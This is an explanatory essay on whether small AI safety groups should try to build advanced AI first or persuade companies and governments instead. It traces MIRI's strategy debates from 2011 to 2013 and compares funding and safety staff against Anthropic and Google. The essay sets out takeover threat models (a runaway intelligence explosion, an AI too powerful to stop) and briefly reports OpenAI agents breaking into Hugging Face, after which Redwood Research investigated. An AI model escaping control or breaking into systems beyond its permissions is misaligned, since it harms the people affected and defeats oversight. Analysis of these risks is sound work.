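# Should a small AI safety organisation try to build advanced AI first, or persuade those who will?

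## The question and where it came from

A small AI safety organisation is a nonprofit or research group of a few to a few hundred people whose main aim is to reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Suppose one such group has a few million dollars a year and believes that the first very capable AI system may determine how the future goes. Companies with thousands of times its money may well build that system. The group can try to build it before they do, or try to become one of those companies. It can also try to influence how the companies build AI, or persuade governments and voters to restrain them.

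People first argued over this choice in and around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, and it was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. Much of the debate's vocabulary comes from arguments between 2011 and 2014 over the institute's plans.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Early disputes often assumed something much stronger. In his 2012 critique *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky summarised the institute's position and took AGI to mean a computer "vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way". A company whose software matches a good accountant has a valuable product, but it doesn't control the future. The claim that the first AGI will determine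 the future therefore requires either the stronger definition or a fast route from the weaker kind of system to the stronger.

The usual candidate for that route is an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems improving AI systems. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, traces the idea to I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter. They would then find further improvements and far surpass human intelligence. The institute's stated aim was to reduce the risk of catastrophe from such a process.

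Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, and the word also refers to research on how to do so. Yudkowsky's usual example of failure is an AI whose makers wanted human happiness, but which maximises the number of smiling faces and so fills the universe with them. Not everyone in the field found failures of this kind plausible, then or later.

"Friendly AI" is an older and narrower term than "alignment". Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, used it for a mind whose design features and architecture make it benevolent. Karnofsky called an AI Friendly if its utility function, the score over possible outcomes that it tries to maximise, is reasonably in harmony with what people want. People can do alignment research on a system that somebody else has built, but Friendly AI is something to build from the start. Anyone who thought in those terms was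 therefore already leaning towards the view that a small group should build AI itself.

Two more terms come from charity work. A theory of change is a stated chain of steps from what an organisation does to the outcome it wants. An example is "We prove theorems, a company's engineers read them, and the company builds a safer system", and a critic can dispute any of its steps. The marginal effect of a dollar or a researcher is the difference one more makes, given what everyone else already does. A tenth person on a neglected problem may matter more than a thousandth on a problem that companies would staff anyway.

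### The institute that meant to build it

MIRI's original aim in 2000, according to its own history, was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years, Yudkowsky had concluded that giving such a system humane values was a problem in its own right, and the institute shifted most of its research to that problem.

The institute still intended to build advanced AI itself after this change of direction. MIRI (2014) described its founding premise as being that creating a Friendly AI might be an especially efficient way to do good, since future people vastly outnumber those alive now. Yudkowsky argued that nobody would get a Friendly AI unless somebody built one, so the institute would build it.

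In February 2011 the organisation was far from starting to build a Friendly AI. Its staff told Karnofsky (2011), who was interviewing them for the charity evaluator GiveWell, that they spent about $500,000 a year and were still laying the groundwork. Once that was done and they had the right team, the project "could cost several million dollars per year". They described their mission as making sure that a Friendly AI comes before an unfriendly one. This left open who would build it, but their list of activities suggested that they meant to do so themselves. Yudkowsky planned to attend an AGI conference at Google to make connections for a future team. Under "evangelism" the staff listed getting more people interested, also to help assemble that team.

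Karnofsky raised the alternative three months later, in a call with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor to the institute. He asked whether Tallinn would rather see the institute raise awareness of the problem or develop tools to address it. Tallinn replied that tools were clearly more valuable, according to the transcript that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) edited together. Karnofsky answered that the real issue was whether this team could make any at this time. Dario Amodei, also on the call, wondered whether Google or Facebook might within a few years produce insights that changed everyone's view of intelligent systems and made the institute's work irrelevant. Tallinn doubted that such companies would, with Google as a possible exception, and expected more from neuroscientists and start-ups.

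In his 2012 critique, Karnofsky summarised the institute's reasoning step by step. An AGI may arrive within 20 to 100 years. It will probably try to maximise some utility function, and it will be too powerful for people to stop. Unless its makers take great care, that function will leave out most of what people value. So somebody has to work out a theory of friendliness beforehand. Karnofsky noted that whoever developed the theory could either use it to build a Friendly AI directly or share it, so that others working on AGI would be more likely to build a Friendly one.

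Karnofsky had doubts about both options. Even if the institute built its system and a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people checked the argument for its safety, he put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90% once someone switched it on, though he admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure. He doubted that passing the theory on would help, because a programmer reckless enough to release an unsafe system in a race for power would be unlikely to adopt a theory that slowed the project down. He thought security measures were the right defence against such people. He also thought the institute had neglected a safer kind of machine, a "tool" that works out options and displays them, as Google Maps does with routes, and leaves the user to act on them. GiveWell did not recommend the institute to donors.

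Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, answered at length in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012). He agreed that Friendly AI was very hard but argued that not trying was worse, because an unfriendly AI would then almost certainly arrive. This is a fair argument that someone should try, but it does little to show that it should be a nonprofit with a budget of half a million dollars. The advantages he claimed for the institute were of a different kind. He said it was free of university bureaucracy, could reach young mathematicians in unusual ways, such as through the popular Harry Potter story Yudkowsky was publishing online, and could write down the open problems for others to work on.

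Muehlhauser was less sure than Yudkowsky that the institute should build anything. MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013) explains in a note that the two compromised when they revised the bylaws in early 2013. The new mission was to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence "has a positive impact", with research and raising awareness first among the listed means. Building such a system remained on the list, to be done if necessary. That spring MIRI (2013) also announced a shift towards the mathematics of Friendly AI.

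### The meeting of 27 October 2013

Half a year later, five people met to debate whether this was a good strategy. MIRI published a summary of their disagreements and a 62-page edited transcript.

| Participant | In October 2013 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Research fellow at MIRI | Stayed at MIRI; co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book about the danger of superhuman AI |
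| Luke Muehlhauser | Executive director of MIRI | Left the post in 2015 and joined Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation |
| Holden Karnofsky | Co-chief executive of GiveWell | Led Open Philanthropy, then joined the AI company Anthropic |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Graduate student in computer science at Stanford | Became a professor at the University of California, Berkeley |
| Dario Amodei | Postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford | Worked at OpenAI, then co-founded Anthropic and became its chief executive |

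The 2012 critic later ran Open Philanthropy, a foundation that paid for much of MIRI's work. It had given MIRI more than $14.7 million by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

Near the start of the transcript, which carries the title Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Karnofsky put three questions to his hosts:

- Should MIRI think mainly about building its own Friendly AI, perhaps with another organisation, or about producing public goods, that is, results that anyone can use?
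- Are the technical problems it has chosen likely to be of value, either to its own future team or to others?
- Is the community it engages the one that matters most?

Yudkowsky had already answered the first. He thought civilisation was not handling the problem and did not expect that to change, so the mission was "just go do it". He did not insist that MIRI do the work itself, but he required a project that had worked from the ground up with far more concern for safety than any he could see. He had little hope of approaching some other AGI project in 30 years' time with a set of results to make its system safe. Yudkowsky was the best-known defender of "build first", and his version of it therefore covers MIRI or a project very like it. He leaned towards a small team because he saw almost nobody else attempting the work.

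Muehlhauser himself asked how a team at a nonprofit would build a Friendly AI before the rest of the world built an AGI, and called the objection quite reasonable. Yudkowsky did not answer the objection, but said that he did not really think in those terms and instead looked at the problem and tried to pull resources towards it. Karnofsky believed the problem was too big for any team that Yudkowsky could assemble, and wanted MIRI to win over mainstream AI researchers.

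Late in the day, Karnofsky restated his three questions as whether friendliness has to be built in from the ground up, whether engaging academics is worthwhile, and whether MIRI's research agenda is any good. He no longer asked who should build advanced AI. MIRI's summary of disagreements also omits that question and deals mostly with how AI systems will work and how academics behave. The choice of strategy depends on beliefs about these subjects, but the participants argued much less about the choice itself than about the technical premises.

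### Four answers

The answers that people have since given to the question come down to four:

- Build first: develop the first very capable AI system oneself, or in a project of like-minded people, with safety in the design from the beginning.
- Grow into a large developer: create a company that trains the most capable systems, and use that position to make its own systems safer and to influence its rivals.
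- Persuade and equip the companies: give the large developers the research, the staff and the reasons to build more safely than they otherwise would.
- Persuade governments and the public: get legislators and voters to constrain, slow or stop the development of such systems.

The two options Karnofsky set out in 2012 did not include growing into a large developer, though he had come close to proposing it the year before. In 2011 he told the institute's staff that if they really had unusual insights into AGI, they should be able to market innovations in harmless areas such as speech recognition and translation, which would bring profits and standing. The staff disagreed, arguing that knowledge generally useful for building AGI could work directly against their mission if it got out.

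That worry about leaks also shows why building first and influencing whoever is first are separate plans, even when both begin with the same mathematics. A group that wants to win has a reason to keep its results secret, because a rival could use them to get there sooner, but a group that wants to influence the winner achieves nothing until the rival has read them. Muehlhauser said at the 2013 meeting that much of the real disagreement was about whether most of the problem could be tackled in public. Yudkowsky said that about a tenth of Friendly AI was the part about goals, and the rest was building an AI to an unusually rigorous standard. If he was right, nobody could publish most of a design for Friendly AI without also publishing much of a design for AGI. The two plans also fail in different ways. A builder that comes second has lost unless it can hand over its work in time, whereas an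 adviser doesn't need to be first but fails if the developer declines its advice.

The word "outreach" has caused similar confusion. At the meeting, Steinhardt used it to mean getting AI builders to adopt a safe design early. He described a sliding scale. The more technical safety research a group does, the later in a system's development its methods can be added, while a method that must be built in from the start needs less research and "much more outreach". This differs from the public outreach that MIRI cut back in 2013, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It also differs from the public outreach to which MIRI shifted much of its focus in 2023, which calls for a halt to AI development and is aimed at policymakers and ordinary citizens.

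Company outreach means persuading or equipping the leaders and staff of AI developers to build more safely. Public outreach means persuading governments, legislators and voters to constrain or slow those developers. The 2013 discussion moved from company outreach to public outreach within a minute. Karnofsky proposed convincing the researchers in Steinhardt's field that the danger was real. Yudkowsky replied with the example of the physicist Leo Szilard, whose campaign over the nuclear chain reaction led to a letter from Einstein to President Roosevelt, and said he doubted a president would act on such a letter now. Karnofsky and Amodei thought it relatively easy to rally people behind a safety concern, while Yudkowsky thought it hard. But a president's failure to act on a warning would not show that engineers would ignore it too, and convincing engineers would not be enough to produce a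 law.

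## How large the gap is in money, staff and computing power

Small safety organisations have far less money than the large developers, but the gap in safety staff can be much smaller. MIRI planned to spend about $8 million in 2026, while Anthropic was spending about 2,500 times as much on computing and infrastructure. By one outside count, Anthropic had about four times as many people working on safety as a nonprofit with a staff of thirty. A small group would have to close the spending gap to train a leading model, but it can mostly ignore that gap if it wants to prove theorems, test other people's systems or advise a legislator.

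### MIRI and Google in 2013

MIRI published an itemised account of its fundraising for the year of the strategy meeting. MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) lists this income from March 2013 to the end of February 2014:

- $525,000 from Jed McCaleb, in a cryptocurrency called XRP
- $250,000 from Peter Thiel
- $100,000 from Jaan Tallinn
- $690,000 from other individuals, including matching gifts from companies
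- $89,000 of donations in kind
- $5,000 from schemes such as a MIRI-branded payment card

These items add up to about $1.66 million in income, though spending may have differed. MIRI put the growth over the previous year at about 75%. The largest item, XRP, was hard to value because MIRI had sold only about a quarter of it by late March 2014, for about $227,000. McCaleb, Thiel and Tallinn together gave more than half of the total. MIRI had three full-time researchers. Muehlhauser thought there was a substantial chance that MIRI would miss its $1.7 million target for the following year.

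Google reported about $8 billion of research and development expenses for 2013, roughly 4,800 times MIRI's income. Most of that money had nothing to do with AGI, so the ratio measures what Google could have spent on AGI. MIRI's staff estimated in 2011 that building a Friendly AI would cost several million dollars a year. By that estimate, MIRI in 2013 needed to grow perhaps threefold, and Google's budget hardly mattered as long as Google wasn't trying to build AGI.

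### The same comparison in 2026

MIRI now has the several million dollars a year that its staff once thought the project would cost. MIRI (2025) told donors that it expected to have spent about $7.1 million in 2025, and its median projection for 2026 was $8 million, with an upper end above $10 million. Its budget has changed little for years. MIRI (2024) reported spending between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023. It spent the least in 2022, around the time it scaled back its alignment research.

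Some technical groups have more money. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be untrustworthy, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). In 2026 Coefficient Giving also committed up to $160 million to Resolution, a new nonprofit for alignment research, which Observer described as its biggest grant for technical AI safety so far.

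Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 made some of its costs public. *From record IPO to market surge* (Israel National News, 2026) reports that the company spent nearly $9 billion on infrastructure and computing power in the first half of the year and about $5 billion more in the third quarter. The third-quarter rate comes to about $20 billion a year, or $2.3 million an hour. At that rate, MIRI's budget for all of 2026 would last three and a half hours, Redwood's whole grant about 16 hours, and the commitment to Resolution about three days.

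Part of Anthropic's computing serves paying customers, so the $20 billion overstates what the company spends on training new models. Those customers also pay for that computing, whereas a nonprofit renting the same machines would have to rely on donations. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about $17 billion, so it took in the equivalent of MIRI's annual budget in a little over an hour.

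The fall in the ratio from 4,800 in 2013 to 2,500 in 2026 doesn't show that the gap has halved, because the two ratios rest on different kinds of spending. The Google figure covers research on all of a large company's varied products, while the Anthropic figure covers only computing and infrastructure at a company founded in 2021 whose whole business is advanced AI. In 2013, MIRI was small compared with what a rich company might one day spend on AGI. In 2026, Anthropic is one of several companies actually spending that money.

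### Staff

The gap in people is much narrower. Anthropic had 5,300 employees when it listed, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press report published by KSL. That is about 177 times the staff of a thirty-person nonprofit. But most of Anthropic's employees work on products, sales, infrastructure and the next model, and a safety organisation doesn't need to match them.

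The best available count of safety staff inside the companies comes from Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London. A Bloomberg columnist, whose article Mint republished, asked the firm to investigate after the companies declined to give her figures. In March 2026, Glass.ai put the number of full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI at 373 out of more than 11,000 employees, or about one in thirty. Anthropic employed 119 of the 373.

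Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people whose work looked safety-related. It included people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", people who take part in bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws) and fellows on temporary contracts. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic replied that the estimates were too low but again declined to give their own. Anthropic said that safety work runs through all its key teams and that the figure of 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI. xAI did not respond.

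The objection is plausible, because an engineer may work on safety within a general training team without her LinkedIn profile showing it. But the count could also be too high for a comparison with small safety organisations, since it includes people who secure systems against intruders or keep chatbots from harming users' mental health. These are safety jobs, but few small safety organisations exist to do them. The companies could resolve the uncertainty by publishing their own numbers.

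By Glass.ai's figure, Anthropic has four safety staff for each person in a thirty-person nonprofit. Even if the true number of safety staff were three times higher, the ratio would be twelve to one, still far below the 2,500 to one for money and computing power.

Researchers' tools matter as well as their numbers. Researchers inside a company have much better tools than those outside, for as long as management allows it, because they can use the company's computers and work on models that outsiders have not seen. In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to its new safety team, called Superalignment. At Anthropic's present rate of spending, a fifth of the computing power would be worth about $4 billion a year, or 500 times MIRI's budget. Within a year, OpenAI had dissolved the team and both of its leaders had left.

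### Which gap matters for which task

| Small organisation | Large developer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's income, March 2013 to February 2014: $1.66 million | Google's research and development, 2013: about $8 billion | 4,800 |
| MIRI's median budget for 2026: $8 million | Anthropic's computing and infrastructure, at its third-quarter rate in 2026: $20 billion a year | 2,500 |
| Redwood Research's grant: $36 million | The same $20 billion | 560 |
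| Commitment to Resolution: up to $160 million | The same $20 billion | 125 |
| A nonprofit with 30 staff | All Anthropic employees, November 2026: 5,300 | 177 |
| A nonprofit with 30 staff | Anthropic's safety staff in the Glass.ai count, March 2026: 119 | 4 |

The ratios for Redwood and Resolution treat each grant as one year's spending. If the money has to last several years, the yearly gap is several times wider.

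Whether a group can train a leading model depends on how much computing it has compared with its competitors. At 2026 prices, MIRI's entire budget for 2,500 years would pay for one year of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure. Computing gets cheaper and methods improve, so a poorer group can eventually do what a richer one did some years before, but by then the richer group has advanced further. Anyone who wants a small group to build advanced AI first has to argue that it could do so with far less computing than the companies use.

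A shortage of people would be less of an obstacle. About a dozen researchers, at a company of roughly 4,000, did most of DeepMind's work on protein folding, which won its co-founder Demis Hassabis a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry. A nonprofit can hire a dozen people, but DeepMind's team worked for Google, which could pay for whatever computing they needed.

Mathematical research takes salaries, time and capable people. In its review of 2013, MIRI counted about 25 past workshop participants who had performed well and about 40 promising applicants. For a group of three researchers, that was a large supply of possible colleagues. They could work on proofs without a data centre, and Google's $8 billion did not make that work harder.

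Testing another developer's systems takes some computing power, but it depends mainly on that developer's permission. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research as one of two outside groups to investigate. Redwood, a nonprofit with a $36 million grant, was able to examine what the agents had done even though OpenAI was far wealthier and was then seeking money at a valuation above a trillion dollars. But Redwood could do this only because OpenAI let it in. More money would not have bought it the same access to a developer that preferred to keep outsiders away.

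Writing and advising need the least equipment. MIRI had roughly seven full-time communications staff in 2025, counting Yudkowsky and its president, Nate Soares, and that year the two men's book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. By MIRI's own account, several members of Congress said the book had affected their thinking, but this doesn't show that it changed any votes. A few people can also write influential documents inside the companies. One person was the main author of Anthropic's 84-page constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave. An outsider would have needed no computing power to persuade that author to change a paragraph.

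Organisations that persuade governments have rich opponents and allies, so their budgets should be compared with what others spend on politics. In 2026, Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group that advocates AI safeguards. That is more than twelve times what MIRI planned to spend on outreach that year.

### Research and advocacy in the same totals

MIRI's median projection for its 2026 spending is $8 million, made up of about $3.2 million for outreach, $2.6 million for operations and $2.3 million for research (the parts add up to slightly more because of rounding). Research includes most of its governance work, such as drafting an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. MIRI supports only a small amount of technical alignment research, so comparing its budget with that of a company's alignment team would mean comparing spending on different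 activities.

Totals for the whole field have the same problem on a larger scale. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and critic of the movement, has documented hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation of advanced AI or a moratorium. She traces much of their money to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin and the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried. Fortune (2025) reported her estimate that these donors had put more than $1 billion into efforts to "study or mitigate" existential risk from AI. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, cited her research as evidence that public distrust of AI is manufactured.

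A total for studying and mitigating a risk includes both mathematicians' salaries and campaign costs. It therefore doesn't show how much the donors spent on changing public opinion, which is what Sacks wanted to establish, or how much they spent on technical research. Whether $1 billion is a lot also depends on the task. It would fund MIRI's planned outreach for about 300 years but Anthropic's computing for less than three weeks.

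Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, but that total includes money for global health, animal welfare and other causes, so it overstates the funding for AI safety. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, more than six times its largest commitment to technical AI safety.

### Money that has arrived and money that people have promised

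Some new money has already reached small organisations. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that its December 2025 fundraiser, the first in six years, raised $3.4 million against a goal of $6 million. About 350 donors gave $1.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, added $1.6 million in matching funds. An anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million and Moskovitz gave $10 million. MIRI says its reserves roughly tripled, which would bring them to about $26 million on its earlier figures, enough for three years at its planned budget. Moskovitz gave more than five times as much as the 350 donors combined, so MIRI depends on a few rich people at least as heavily as it did in 2013.

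Anthropic's listing could release far larger sums. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) sets out what the company, its employees and its founders have promised and how binding each promise is.

| Source | Size | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 846.8 million shares, worth about $74 billion at $87.64 a share | Anthropic has put the shares into the fund but has announced no timetable for giving money away |
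| Employees' pledged shares | About $23 billion at $95 a share (TechCrunch's estimate) | Most employees cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match for those pledges | About $53 billion at $95 a share (TechCrunch's estimate) | One or three shares for each share pledged, depending on how long the employee has been there |
| The seven founders' pledge of 80% of their equity | About $112 billion at $83 a share | Revocable and not legally binding; some of their shares stay locked for up to a year |
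| Bay Area nonprofits, labour-market research and a fellowship programme | $400 million in total | Committed in cash terms, with only part of it paid out |

Nobody has said how much of this money will go to reducing the risks of advanced AI. The $400 million at the bottom of the table is the most certain, but most of it serves other purposes: local charities, the effects of AI on jobs, and a scheme that places early-career workers at nonprofits to help those nonprofits use AI. Employees may also put their shares into donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts with no annual payout requirement, so a gift can sit in one for years before a working charity receives it.

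Anthropic itself got its money from the listing immediately. It sold 956 million new shares at $83 each and planned to place another $26 billion of shares with companies such as Google and Microsoft, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The total is about $105 billion before fees, enough to pay for five years of computing at the third-quarter rate. Before any donated shares could help narrow the gap, the listing had widened it for anyone hoping to outbuild Anthropic.

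A small group that wants to build first should not count on the promised money, although it would be enough at the offer price to pay for a leading model. At that price, the first four rows of the table come to nearly $250 billion, about twelve years of Anthropic's present spending on computing and infrastructure. But Anthropic wholly owns the Public Benefit Fund, and its founders and staff hold the rest of what was promised. They have little reason to finance a competitor, because their gifts lose value if Anthropic's share price falls.

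A small fraction of the philanthropy expected from AI wealth would be enough for almost every kind of AI safety work except building advanced AI. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, projects that this wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy once both Anthropic and OpenAI have gone public. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe separately estimated intended giving at $37 billion a year or more. Both figures cover all causes. If AI safety received 1% of Berger's sum, it would have $400 million a year, fifty times MIRI's budget and one fiftieth of what Anthropic spends on computing. With 10%, it would have $4 billion a year, less than Anthropic spends on computing and infrastructure in a quarter.

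The effect on staff would be much greater. If a researcher costs a nonprofit $400,000 a year, including overheads, then 373 researchers, the number Glass.ai found across all four companies, would cost about $150 million a year. Coefficient's commitment to Resolution could pay for that many people for about a year. One percent of Berger's $40 billion could pay for a thousand researchers for a year.

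It is unclear whether they could find a thousand good ones. The blogger thezvi has helped the Survival and Flourishing Fund choose its grants three times. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025), he writes that he struggled to find worthy applications in 2021, but found plenty in 2024 and even more in 2025, many of them from groups growing beyond what the fund could support. So the shortage shifted from projects to money within four years, and it could shift back just as fast. Kumar Garg, the president of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches funders with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that spending philanthropic money is hard and "not an automatic step".

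OpenAI's contribution is harder to estimate. The company may go public as early as 2027, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns part of OpenAI, could make very large grants. Its board includes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former US government official (80,000 Hours, 2026). Safety researchers therefore have a knowledgeable person on the board, but they can't infer from this how much the foundation will spend on their work.

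All of this money depends on the value of AI companies. In October 2026, the grantmaker Austin Chen asked colleagues about the risk of a crash. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen 2026) defines a crash as a fall of about 80% in the leading companies' value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported that Claude put the chance at 10%, but said their own guess would have been higher. Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn are also heavily exposed to AI, so these older donors might not be able to step in if the newer ones lost their fortunes.

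If the price fell 80% from its late November level, the Public Benefit Fund, the employees' pledges and the match would together be worth about $29 billion instead of about $144 billion, still more than three times what Coefficient has directed to all its causes since 2014. The greater harm would be to organisations that had already hired people because they were counting on promised shares. Another of Chen's commenters was less worried, arguing that funding might be worth much less if AI companies had crashed.

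## The case that a small group can build AI first

No small group can outspend Google or Anthropic. Anyone who thinks that one could still build advanced AI before them has to believe that money and headcount matter much less than they appear to. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser gave reasons for believing this between 2011 and 2013, when few companies were trying to build AGI at all. Their reasons come down to four premises:

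1. Confusion holds AI back more than a shortage of labour does, so a few excellent researchers can beat a large programme.
2. Science speeds up very little when more scientists join it.
3. An intelligence explosion can turn a small lead into a decisive one.
4. Few organisations select for philosophical skill, so a small group can gather much of it.

If insight matters more than labour and extra scientists add little, a small team could build advanced AI first. In an intelligence explosion, even a lead of a few months would matter. MIRI, or a group like it, might have the necessary insights because of its philosophical skill.

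### Insight instead of labour

In June 2011 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson at Jane Street, a trading firm, and compared building a mind with building a star. People know that a star is hard to build because somebody would have to gather an enormous amount of hydrogen. Nobody knew how to build a mind, so the task felt very hard, but he argued that this feeling didn't show how much work would remain once people understood the problem. According to *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, he concluded that someone needed to find bright enough researchers, bring them together and let them work without having to give anyone a progress report in two years. He wasn't very afraid of a government project, because he didn't think anyone could build AI simply by using more people or computers.

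Yudkowsky borrowed the phrase "brain in a box in a basement" to describe the winner. He pictured a team much like the AGI projects of the day finding some deep new insights, adding them to what other scientists had published, and building an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. He guessed this would take about ten more insights as big as Judea Pearl's work on causality. He was sure the number was neither one nor a thousand, but admitted this was an intuition and hard to support with experiments.

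He also thought the brain's design had to be simpler than Windows Vista, because human DNA holds about 750 megabytes and he took most of that to be junk. Readers of the transcript disputed how much of the DNA does nothing. A more serious difficulty is that even a short design may take a great deal of computing power to discover and train. A brain built from the genome still needs years of experience before it can do anything useful.

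A small group would also have to stay ahead. Yudkowsky told the audience that the institute planned to "keep all of our most important insights private" and hoped that everyone else would publish theirs. The institute would then have its own private insights as well as the field's published results, while its rivals would have only the published results.

### Science and headcount

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argued that science gains far more from an extra decade than from extra scientists. The number of scientists had grown vastly, yet by his judgement the world had changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He warned that he was summarising many fields he knew only from a distance.

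Yudkowsky also cited a 1999 chess match in which Garry Kasparov played a "World Team" over the internet. More than 50,000 people took part at least once, about 5,000 voted on a typical move, and several strong young players coordinated them. The team played far better than its individual members could have, but Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. Yudkowsky attributed the result to how poorly people share thoughts, since one player could not copy a careful analysis into a hundred other heads and then merge what they found. He later learned that Kasparov had been reading the World Team's forum during the game, and added a note that this substantially weakened the evidence.

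Yudkowsky considered several explanations for why adding scientists produces so little extra progress. Problems may get harder as fields grow, discoveries may have to come one after another, leaving extra people with nothing to do while they wait, or organisations may waste talent. His own half-serious suggestion, the "hero theory", was that an organisation has room for one to five people who are allowed to be important, and everyone else stops trying. This would explain why a ten-person start-up often seems about as innovative as a corporation of ten thousand. He did not find the mechanism overwhelmingly plausible and said this kind of sociology was not his field.

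If discoveries must come in sequence, a small group loses little by being small, but a thousand copies of an AI researcher would also achieve little more than one, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely. Yudkowsky saw this and favoured the explanations that blame human institutions, which would not apply to an AI. But a company can fix its institutional problems more easily than it can change the order in which discoveries depend on one another. For example, it can put ten good people in a separate building and leave them alone.

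Diminishing returns on headcount would shrink the larger group's advantage but not eliminate it. If the speed of research rises with the fourth root of the number of researchers, for example, 3,000 researchers would still work about three times as fast as 30 equally good ones. To win, the 30 would have to be much better than the 3,000, or work on something that the 3,000 had overlooked.

### How a small lead could become decisive

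Yudkowsky described the intelligence explosion with a quantity from nuclear physics, k, the number of further fissions that each fission causes. When k is above one, the reaction grows. In his version, each improvement that an AI makes to itself leads to k further improvements. He had to assume three things for the process to run away quickly:

- The AI gets large gains from doing better computer science than the people who built it.
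- It gets them from computing power that it already has or can rent quickly, without waiting for new chip factories.
- It can go on reinvesting these gains until it is far better than people at solving problems.

Speed matters because gains compound. Yudkowsky compared an investment that grows 100-fold in a year with one that grows 0.1% in an hour. Reinvested every hour for a year, the second grows more than 6,000-fold. An AI that could improve its own code by 0.1% an hour would therefore do better to keep rewriting it than to wait for better chips.

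His evidence that such gains exist came from evolution and psychology. He saw no sign in the fossil record that each improvement in the brains of human ancestors took evolution much longer than the last. Most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, which suggests plenty of room for improvement above the human level. In the 2011 debate he added that a human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet four chimpanzees can't compete with one person. He expected a single AI project to cross a similar threshold while everyone else was still relying on human brains.

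In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky started with humanity's total brainpower and subtracted everyone who is not a scientist, every scientist who is not productive, the hours spent on other things, and the effort lost in schooling and in explaining ideas to one another. He suspected that "a moderately well-funded project" could buy enough computing power to match what remained. If so, a group with a few million dollars might not have needed Google's data centres.

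All of this would help whoever crosses the threshold first, which might not be a small group. Yudkowsky expected AI to be "mostly about algorithms", but he couldn't rule out that a large agency would build it on huge amounts of hardware. He thought better algorithms might then bring even greater gains, because there would be more hardware to run them on. The agency would get those gains, and a small group would have no time to catch up.

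### Philosophical skill, and who would do the building

Muehlhauser set out the last premise in a discussion on the website LessWrong. The discussion began when Hallquist (2013), in *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers*, wondered why Yudkowsky thought an organisation like MIRI could beat Google or the US Department of Defense to human-level AI.

Muehlhauser agreed that the easiest way to AGI was probably to gather many researchers and a lot of computing power, combine specialised modules with very general learning algorithms, and let the resulting system start improving itself by accident. He called this "Kludge AI" and said that Larry Page of Google was trying it. He didn't expect Page to succeed, but thought that China, the US National Security Agency, Google or Goldman Sachs might well do so with the computing power available 35 years later, around 2048.

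A small group that understood more might still build advanced AI first. Muehlhauser thought that top philosophical skill was extremely rare, that few computer scientists had any reason to develop it, and that hedge funds, the NSA and Google didn't select for it, partly because they didn't know what it looked like. He thought MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and their friends might therefore "grab a surprisingly large share" of the best people who combined mathematics with philosophy.

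One reader asked what made MIRI better placed than IBM to recognise such people, since philosophical skill is harder to measure than most skills. Another suspected that MIRI had redefined a good philosopher as one who did things its way. These objections are reasonable, because a donor could check someone's mathematics contest results but had no comparable test for philosophical insight. Large developers have also begun to hire people trained in philosophy, including the main author of Anthropic's constitution for Claude.

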